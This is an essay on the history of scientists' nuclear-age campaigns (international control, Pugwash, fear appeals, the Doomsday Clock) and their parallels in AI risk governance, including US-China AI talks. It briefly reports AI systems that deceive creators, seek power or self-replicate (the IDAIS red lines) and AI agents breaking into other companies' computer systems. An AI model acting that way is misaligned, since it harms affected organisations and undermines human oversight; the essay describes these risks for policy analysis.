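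Bostrom came closer to the atomic scientists' reasoning in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the 2019 paper that features a fictional Szilard. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains one, and that drawing it would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless we had become much better at policing individuals and governing relations between states.

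In Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the remedy depends on who could do the damage. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, the police would have to stop every attempt, and Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a device that constantly records what they do. If the danger came from governments that could win by striking first, the world would need an authority strong enough to restrain them. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend building the surveillance system now.

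Bostrom and Lilienthal's board agree that voluntary restraint is too weak when one violation could be disastrous. The board could give its proposed authority limited powers because nobody can build a fission bomb without uranium or something made from uranium or thorium. Bostrom does not know which invention will be the dangerous one, so his authority would need the power to monitor the general population. A government with that power could do far more harm than one that owned uranium and thorium mines.

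Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a repressive world regime, which he classed as a "shriek", and a misguided world government that halted progress, which he classed as a "crunch". The economist Bryan Caplan developed the objection to world government in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 collection that Bostrom co-edited. An ordinary dictatorship has neighbours, so its subjects can flee, its officials can see that other systems work better, and a rival may defeat it. A world dictatorship would face none of these pressures and could last much longer. Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that one will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Trying to establish a world authority could also be dangerous. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use its atomic monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international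 control, even at the risk of war.

The usual proposal for AI is milder. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, which could inspect systems and require audits above a certain level of capability or computing power. Under the IAEA, founded in 1957, governments own the reactors and inspectors check that they have not diverted the material to weapons. This is close to the system Lilienthal's board had rejected.

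Later in 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a plan closer to the board's, in which one multinational laboratory would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe had already drawn openly on the Baruch plan and its failure for lessons about AI, in a 2021 report for a research centre in Oxford. They found that even radical plans can win serious support when a danger is new and vivid.

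Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. But the same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or train a dangerous model, so an inspector who finds them still has to learn what their owner is doing with them. International ownership, as proposed in 1946, was meant to solve this problem for nuclear material. Anyone with access to a trained model can also copy it, which is impossible with plutonium.

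Politics is as much of an obstacle as it was then. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), governments agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of AI alone. But President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An AI authority would be of little use without the United States, home to most of the leading developers, just as an atomic authority would have been without the Soviet Union.

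### How Pugwash worked

The Pugwash conferences required much less of governments than international control did. Twenty-two scientists came to the first one in 1957, including seven Americans, three Soviets and a Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan. They attended as individuals, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments to them, and they met in private, so they didn't have to speak with newspaper coverage in mind. They preferred problems where physics could narrow disagreements. Some also had influence with people in power. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer, attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

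The test ban shows what such meetings could do and how hard their effect is to measure. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how to police a ban on underground nuclear tests. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a distant seismograph. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, but the Soviets suspected the inspectors would be spies.

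At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed that each country accept sealed, automatic seismic stations on its territory, soon known as "black boxes". International staff would collect the records. Instruments close to the source can better distinguish an earthquake from a bomb, so fewer inspectors would need to visit. In December Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Kennedy accepting three such stations, along with two or three inspections a year.

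The deal then failed over the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had told the Soviets a few would be enough, but Kennedy wanted eight to ten. The Americans later came down to seven, but the Soviets would not go above three. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside. The treaty did not need the black boxes because it did not cover underground tests.

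The scientists had therefore moved the Soviet position on a question that the treaty avoided. Their proposal may still have helped by keeping the negotiations going and showing that the Soviets would accept some foreign instruments. But public anger about fallout and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis also pushed the leaders towards a treaty, and official experts had been discussing seismic detection since 1958. Nobody can say how much credit Pugwash deserves for the result, partly because the privacy that let its members speak freely left historians with few records of who persuaded whom.

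The Soviet members were also less independent than the rules implied. The Communist Party approved who could travel, and those who went had to report back, so they were poorly placed to dissent but useful as messengers. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes one of the fullest cases that contacts between scientists changed Soviet policy. He argues that the centralised state gave outsiders few ways to influence policy, but that an idea could become policy quickly once it reached a receptive leader.

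Scientists eventually installed seismic stations near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, under a 1986 agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Private citizens had shown that a kind of verification many officials thought impossible could work. In 1996 governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with a worldwide network of seismic stations to check compliance, but the treaty has not entered into force.

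### The AI scientists' dialogues

The closest modern parallel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they wanted a shared understanding of the risks and a basis for further cooperation. The participants asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The dialogues also have a direct link to existential-risk studies through Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a participant whom ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists as an author of the joint statement.

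The participants met again in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. The prohibited systems include those that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Venice that September, the participants proposed that developers prove to their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines, and that countries could refuse market access to developers who did not comply. An international body would coordinate the national authorities. The participants also called for research into ways to verify developers' claims, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

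Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the Beijing and Venice statements, joined Yao and others in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The most recent meeting was at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports the participants' warning that, within a year, groups with limited technical skill could gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states now have. They asked countries to work together against such attacks and the misuse of biology.

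The signers in Beijing wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the depths of the Cold War, and that humanity needed to coordinate again. They were openly borrowing from that period, although the sentence does not mention Pugwash, and their claim is more confident than the history of the test ban supports.

The dialogues also differ from Pugwash in that the scientists talk in private but publish a signed statement each time, with recommendations to governments. In effect, they combine the Russell–Einstein Manifesto with a Pugwash workshop. The statements attract attention, and there is some value in Chinese and American scientists signing the same one. But participants who have three days to produce a text that everyone can sign have less time for narrow problems like the one that led to the black boxes.

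### The official channel

In September 2026 the Chinese and US governments began their own talks on AI. The first took place within a round of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said in a statement quoted by Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

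Journalists quickly compared the AI channel between the United States and China to the nuclear hotline, and the headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) called it "nuclear-hotline-style". A closer precedent may be the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement made clear which events required notice, but governments still have to decide what counts as an AI incident.

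Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at other companies that July. He said each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

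Progress since September has been modest. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing AI models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

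Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the new understanding.

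The Chinese and US governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. Three days earlier, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed an agenda in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin. He wanted the two sides to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, since an alert channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

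A channel also fails if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for a security think tank, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing therefore need a habit of talking before an emergency. Pugwash gave American and Soviet scientists that habit, which may have mattered more than any one proposal.

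### How well the Pugwash model fits

Some of the conditions that helped Pugwash exist again. Leading scientists in both countries take the danger seriously, several have met repeatedly, and they have some access to Chinese officials. During the 2025 dialogue in Shanghai, the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, received Hinton and other experts, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). If Evangelista is right about centralised states, a few such meetings could matter a great deal.

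It is less clear that Chinese leaders share the scientists' aims. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety bodies, and thought the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, while the government's immediate priority was economic growth. They also saw obstacles in Washington, where the administration was stressing AI's opportunities over its dangers. The dialogues' best-known Western members, Bengio and Hinton, both work in Canada, and neither has a White House post like the one Wiesner held.

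Companies hold much of the most important knowledge. In 1962 a seismologist could discuss earthquakes without revealing how to build a bomb, but a researcher who explains how a company tests its newest AI model may reveal something about how the model works. A competitor could use that information, and the US government may not want China to have it. The dispute over chips makes talks harder still. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The Cold War superpowers hardly traded in each other's advanced technology, so Pugwash had no comparable commercial dispute to work around.

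The largest gap is that the scientists have no treaty to help with. The black boxes drew attention because negotiators had already agreed on the aim but were stuck on how to verify it. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow for now. According to the public record, trade officials played the leading part in that agreement, and there is no evidence in the record that the scientists' dialogues caused it. Bessent has said that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The London participants had raised the same cyber and biological threats five months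 earlier, but officials had many other reasons to worry about them.

The incident channel could still give scientists the manageable problem of defining an incident precisely enough that an engineer in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco would both report the same event. The governments may not mean the same thing even by the words they already share. Xi has publicly mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but a contributor to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, doubts he means what Western safety researchers mean. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before his speech, used "human control" in a wider sense that includes preserving people's judgement and power. The two governments could therefore agree that AI must stay under human control but disagree about whether humans had lost control.

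## Does alarming the public work?

Private talks between scientists help only if governments are willing to act on them. The atomic scientists hoped that alarming voters would make their government willing, and from 1945 to 1947 they tried to alarm them mainly by describing what an atomic war would be like. Carl Sagan tried something similar in 1983. Existential-risk researchers mostly avoided mass publicity until 2023, when some also began trying to alarm the public.

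### The campaign of 1945–47

According to the Nuclear Museum, Eugene Rabinowitch and John Simpson, two founders of the Bulletin, wrote in *Life* magazine in October 1945 that scientists were morally obliged to warn the public and policymakers about nuclear weapons. Many of their colleagues decided that plain information would not be enough, and they discussed this openly, as Boyer (1998) shows in *Fallout*, a collection of essays on American nuclear culture. The office manager of the Chicago scientists' group advised one of its speakers to "scare them a little" and add some science. The chemist Harold Urey began an article in *Collier's* with "I write this to frighten you".

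The scientists expected frightened people to demand the abolition of atomic weapons, and they presented international control as the only way to achieve it. Magazines and radio stations helped by describing attacks on American cities in detail. In a 1947 *Reader's Digest* story, a radioactive mist over New York left 389,101 people dead or missing within six weeks, including looters shot by the National Guard. One of the magazine's editors asked Oppenheimer to help with a similar article, which the editor wanted to be as sensational as possible within the limits of facts "which are true or which could be true".

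The scientists won their first political fight, but fear was not their main argument. In October 1945 the War Department released the May–Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under military control and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. The American Physical Society describes the scientists' publicity campaign against the bill as unprecedented. They argued for civilian control, said that secrecy would damage science, and called for international control. According to Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), the bill was essentially dead by December. Congress passed the McMahon Act the following summer. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* reports the historian Jessica Wang's view that the scientists' federation succeeded because it organised support among both the public and influential politicians.

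Congress could reject a bill on its own, but international control also needed Stalin's consent, which American voters could not give. Voters were also less frightened than the scientists had hoped. Social scientists interviewed Americans in the summer of 1946, before and after the atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific. Sylvia Eberhart reported in the Bulletin that nearly everyone had heard of the bomb, but most said they worried about it little or not at all. Some saw no point in worrying about something they couldn't control.

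Boyer argues that the fear the scientists raised ultimately supported the arms race. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, the public overwhelmingly backed him. Most Americans had concluded that they would be safest with more and bigger weapons than anyone else.

Rabinowitch had reached much the same conclusion. Writers often credit him with the aim of scaring people into rationality. In a January 1951 Bulletin editorial, which Boyer quotes, he admitted that "while trying to frighten men into rationality", scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred". He thought they had left the public "half-educated", because people had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation offered the best way out.

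David Lilienthal, the former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, worried instead that alarm would lead to apathy. After four scientists warned in 1950 that hydrogen bombs might poison everyone on Earth, he said he wanted "no part of the new Cult of Doom". TIME's *Cult of Doom* quotes his argument that such warnings would not deter the Soviet rulers and would leave Americans feeling helpless. Boyer, by contrast, found that frightened people supported a policy the scientists opposed.

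It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed to the support for armament. Boyer cites Rabinowitch, who was well placed to judge, and the order of events is consistent with his account. But the Soviet bomb and the Korean War would have frightened Americans anyway, and Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb after secret discussions, before the public could say much about it. Boyer also blames Soviet policy and anti-communism for the movement's loss of influence. Drueding puts more weight on anti-communism. From 1947, scientists with left-wing connections had growing trouble getting security clearances, and a congressional committee pursued the physicist Edward Condon, one of the movement's leaders, for years without finding him guilty of anything.

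Boyer also describes a case in which fear worked much better. In the 1950s Americans learned that fallout from weapons tests was leaving radioactive strontium in mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Activist groups mobilised the resulting fear, and Boyer thinks it was crucial in building the political pressure that led to the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. Parents worried about milk could support a specific remedy, a test ban, and governments could carry it out without first agreeing to share control of all atomic energy.

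### Sagan's publicity and its critics

Fear of nuclear war rose again in the early 1980s, and a large American campaign called for a freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile shield, which once again gave frightened people a military remedy to support. Boyer says the proposal undercut the freeze campaign.

Sagan's *Parade* article on nuclear winter came out that October, nearly eight weeks before the paper in *Science*. Other experts had already examined the work in April, when he and his co-authors presented their results to about a hundred scientists at a closed meeting. But most scientists who read the *Parade* article had no technical paper to check it against. When the paper appeared, they had to judge it in the middle of a publicity campaign.

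Nuclear winter research had critics on both sides of the arms debate. Edward Teller, who favoured more weapons, complained in *Nature* in 1984 that using such a speculative theory to call for political action harmed the reputation of science. George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had long supported arms control, called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the same university, wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity".

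In Sagan's defence, nobody could test the theory of nuclear winter without fighting a nuclear war, and one might have started while he waited for better models. But he could have given the same warning about famine without telling millions of newspaper readers that extinction was a real possibility, which was the claim that later models weakened most.

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and Sagan described nuclear winter in the studio discussion that followed. Researchers who surveyed people before and after the broadcast found that it made them think more about nuclear war but hardly changed their views on what to do about it. The surveys are better evidence about the film than about Sagan's theory, but if such a vivid film hardly changed people's views, a magazine article probably did not change them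 much more.

Reagan saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In a *New York Times* interview in February 1985, he brought up nuclear winter and compared it to the cold summer of 1816, which followed a huge volcanic eruption. But he had disliked nuclear weapons for years and had announced his missile shield before Sagan went public. In March 1985 the Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter might be possible, but that it strengthened the case for existing policies, including missile defence. This supports Boyer's view that officials can use fear for purposes the alarmists never intended.

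The best evidence that nuclear winter influenced a leader comes from Mikhail Gorbachev. In an interview in 2000 he said that models by Russian and American scientists had been "a great stimulus" to act against the arms race. He was looking back over more than a decade, and he had other reasons to act, among them the cost of the weapons and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. He also did not depend on the votes of people who had read about nuclear winter in *Parade*. Soviet scientists had run their own climate model, and the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, took part in the international discussions of nuclear winter. If the theory changed Gorbachev's mind, the scientists may have persuaded him directly, much as Pugwash had tried to persuade earlier Soviet leaders.

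Sagan lost some credibility over a later warning. In January 1991, before the Gulf War, he said that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could damage farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops did set fire to the wells, but the smoke stayed too low to spread that far. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes. Critics still cite it against the whole theory of nuclear winter, although burning oil wells and burning cities send smoke to very different heights.

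### What experiments on fear have found

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. In a well-known 1953 experiment, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students talks about tooth decay. The net share who then followed the advice on brushing was 36% after the mildest talk and 8% after the most frightening one. Many people concluded that fear backfires, but most later experiments did not support this.

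In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined about 100 studies and found that stronger fear appeals had small positive effects. On a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one, the correlations were 0.14 with attitudes, 0.11 with intentions and 0.15 with behaviour. People changed their behaviour most when the message described a strong threat and gave them good reason to think they could avoid it. Those who were given a strong threat but little reason to think they could avoid it were the most likely to respond defensively, for instance by denying the danger.

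Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a larger analysis in 2015, covering more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved people by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it did not. Tannenbaum's group found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired.

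In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok used stricter criteria, including only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and then measured what people did. Very few studies qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only if people believed they could act effectively, with an effect of 0.31. The two analyses differ on whether fear helps when people have nothing useful to do, but in both, fear works better when people can do something useful.

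Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti had already given anti-nuclear campaigners similar advice. *Scared stiff* (1986), their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned about "psychic numbing", in which people protect themselves from a terrible thought by ceasing to feel anything about it. It recommended anger, love, hope and action. The article offered practical guidance and reported no new experiment, but the later research supports at least its emphasis on action.

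The results also help explain why the fallout campaign did better than the one for international control. But most of the experiments concern health, where people can protect themselves by quitting smoking or getting vaccinated, whereas nobody can prevent a nuclear war by acting alone. A political campaign can also succeed without changing the average person much, if it persuades a determined minority to press their representatives. And experimenters usually offer people one remedy. In 1950 the government and the scientists offered different remedies for the same fear, and the public preferred the government's.

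### Existential-risk researchers go public

The early research centres had several reasons to avoid alarming people. They wanted academics to take an odd-sounding subject seriously, and the centres worried about AI needed the cooperation of the people building it. Nick Bostrom's paper on information hazards also warned that simply drawing attention to a danger can help someone who wants to do harm. Al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in a 1999 memo that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

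The Future of Life Institute kept journalists out of its first AI conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The open letter that followed called for research on making AI safe and beneficial but did not propose slowing AI development. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who had studied Szilard's warnings, published an essay asking why people who feared that AI might kill everyone had thought so little about slowing it down.

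OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Governments did pay attention, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, though the success of ChatGPT and a May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI had also put the subject in the news.

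Polls show that the public was receptive. In April 2023 YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause, while a differently worded survey by the research group Rethink Priorities put support at 51%. The Pew Research Center, which asked a more general question before and after the letter, found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Pew's figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the warnings rather than to ChatGPT itself, which millions of people had tried by then. The share was still about half in 2025, so two more years of warnings did not push it higher.

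The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed course even more sharply. In 2018 it had decided to keep most of its new research private. By 2024 its main aim was to persuade the public and governments to stop the worldwide development of the most advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller in September 2025. They invited readers to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people agreed to come. Judged by the research on fear, this is a better design than Urey's article because it gives readers something to do, but a march is only a first step towards a worldwide treaty.

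In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. In a poll of 2,000 Americans that the institute released around the same time, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. The institute was campaigning for that position, and the poll does not show how many people would change their vote over it. Smaller groups had turned to protest. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organised demonstrations, and in September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

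### Distraction, numbness and races

Some critics feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured reactions to only a few headlines, so they cannot show how years of such headlines would affect people's concerns.

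The Bulletin has the longest experience of repeating a warning. In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (Mecklin 2025), Kennette Benedict said that people make fun of the Doomsday Clock "but they pay attention to it, and that's the main thing". Ball (2023) had already argued in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock* that a permanent red alert tells people it is too late to act. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), the reporter admitted feeling "numb and cynical" after covering the announcement for a decade. Alexandra Bell answered that traffic to the Bulletin's website was rising. Both could be right, since new readers may arrive while old ones stop listening, and web traffic doesn't measure political pressure.

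Warning of extinction also makes it especially hard to stay credible. If people avert a real danger, the warning looks like a false alarm, and if they fail, nobody will be left to confirm it. Campaigners can protect their credibility somewhat by forecasting smaller events that people can check, but they then risk being wrong in public, as Sagan was about the Kuwait oil fires.

Alarm about a technology may also speed up its development. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone else to accelerate work on human-level AI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to tease a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. These warnings reached a small circle of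 programmers and investors who could respond by building AI themselves, whereas most of the public can only support or oppose what others build. The 2023 pause letter reached both groups, and Elon Musk signed it about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI.

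## Why did later researchers want probabilities instead of a clock?

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known warning to come out of the scientists' movement, and the Bulletin has never attached a probability to it. Existential-risk researchers estimated probabilities from the start. In his 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential catastrophe below 25%. Six years later his institute surveyed participants at an Oxford conference, whose median estimates were a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction through nuclear war.

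Later researchers wanted probabilities mainly to compare one danger with another. The Doomsday Clock covers both nuclear weapons and pandemics, so it can't help a donor choose which to work on, and calculating the expected value of reducing a risk requires an estimate of its size. But some of these researchers liked the Clock, and some distrusted the probabilities. Many of the methods for calculating them also came from the nuclear age.

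### How the Bulletin sets the time

Hyman Goldsmith, one of the founders of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf to design the cover of the June 1947 issue, the first in magazine format. Her husband was a Manhattan Project physicist who had signed Szilard's petition. She drew a clock with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. The Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* quotes her as saying that this time "suited my eye".

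The clock's time became a judgement about danger in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, when Eugene Rabinowitch moved the hands from seven minutes before midnight to three. The Bulletin told readers that it did not expect bombs to fall within a month or a year, but that Americans had reason to be deeply alarmed. The hands reached two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. They were furthest from midnight in 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in their arsenals and the Bulletin chose 17 minutes.

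Rabinowitch consulted advisers but set the Clock himself until he died in 1973, according to Rachel Bronson in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*. The Bulletin's board then took over. In 2008 the organisation split that board in two, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* records, and one half now sets the Clock.

Daniel Holz, who chairs the Science and Security Board, described its procedure to Shapira. Specialists in each area write papers on the past year and present them to the other members. He said the biologists usually give the most frightening presentation. The members then discuss whether the world has become safer or more dangerous and agree on a time. They also consult a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, said in Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* that no equation determines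 the time, but he would not describe the method exactly, "just because that's the policy".

In January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) lists fighting between India and Pakistan, record carbon dioxide levels, mirror bacteria and the military use of AI among the reasons. The board also blamed the rise of nationalistic autocracy, which it thought would make these threats harder to reverse, though it did not consider autocracy an existential threat in itself.

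### What the hands leave out

A reader cannot work out from "85 seconds" how likely a catastrophe is, or over what period. A 5% chance of disaster this year would be an emergency, while 5% over the next thousand years would be remarkably safe, and the Clock's setting doesn't distinguish between them. When Shapira asked Holz for a probability, Holz had to define the disaster and choose a period, roughly a century, before he could answer.

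The Clock also combines dangers that work very differently. A nuclear war would have a definite beginning, but climate change gets worse gradually, so it is hard to know what midnight means for it. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* makes this objection and quotes the nuclear-policy writer Stephen Schwartz, who said that adding climate change had made it impossible to compare later settings with those from before 2007.

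The clock's hands also have little room left to move. In 1949 they moved 240 seconds closer to midnight after a single bomb test, which is more than the whole distance that remained by 2018. In 2025, with wars under way in Ukraine and the Middle East, the board moved them by one second and said that even this indicated extreme danger. World BEYOND War's *Doomsday Clock Needs Adjusting* suggests that the board was hedging so that it would not look foolish if the world survived. Readers also cannot treat the distances as proportions. At 17 minutes the hands were 12 times further from midnight than they are at 85 seconds, but the board has not claimed that the danger is now 12 times greater.

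The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in *Enlightenment Now* that the hands were further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer 2007. The crisis was over within days, as UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) points out, and nobody at the Bulletin could have known what Vasili Arkhipov was doing in his submarine. Rabinowitch also said that the Clock should follow basic changes in a continuous danger, not every rise and fall in international tension. That is a fair answer to Pinker, but it means the Clock cannot show which days war is most likely.

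The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, objects that people who treat every risk as infinite cannot rank risks or accept a small one to reduce a large one. Jonathan Schell had run into the same difficulty when he wrote that a fraction of infinity is still infinity. The board recommends specific measures, which in 2026 included arms talks, a ban on making mirror life and support for renewable energy, but the Clock doesn't show which to try first.

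### Did the later field reject the Clock?

In January 2015 the Bulletin moved the Doomsday Clock from five minutes to midnight to three, and two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford wrote about it. Armstrong, in *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking*, called the Clock "not a bad symbol" and approved of its having no real probabilities. He argued that estimating them would require guessing what a few present and future leaders will decide. It is much easier to say that an unknown risk has gone up or down, and he thought the Clock did this properly.

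Stuart Armstrong objected to the word "doomsday". War and climate change might kill billions of people, but he expected humanity to survive both. He thought engineered diseases or powerful new technologies were more likely to cause a true doomsday, even if such disasters were less probable than war or climate change. He was applying Bostrom's distinction between catastrophe and extinction to the Clock, and did not object to its method.

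His colleague Anders Sandberg called the Clock "probabilistic rhetoric" in *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* (2015). A journalist had asked the Bulletin's panel why anyone should believe the Clock after 68 years without the world ending, and the panel replied that it was not making forecasts. Sandberg took this reply seriously. He thought the Clock measured how urgent the situation felt to the people who set it, and that it could still start a useful discussion. He was more critical a year later, when Live Science's *Is the Doomsday Clock Still Relevant?* reported his view that the symbol had become muddied as the Bulletin added new threats alongside the original one.

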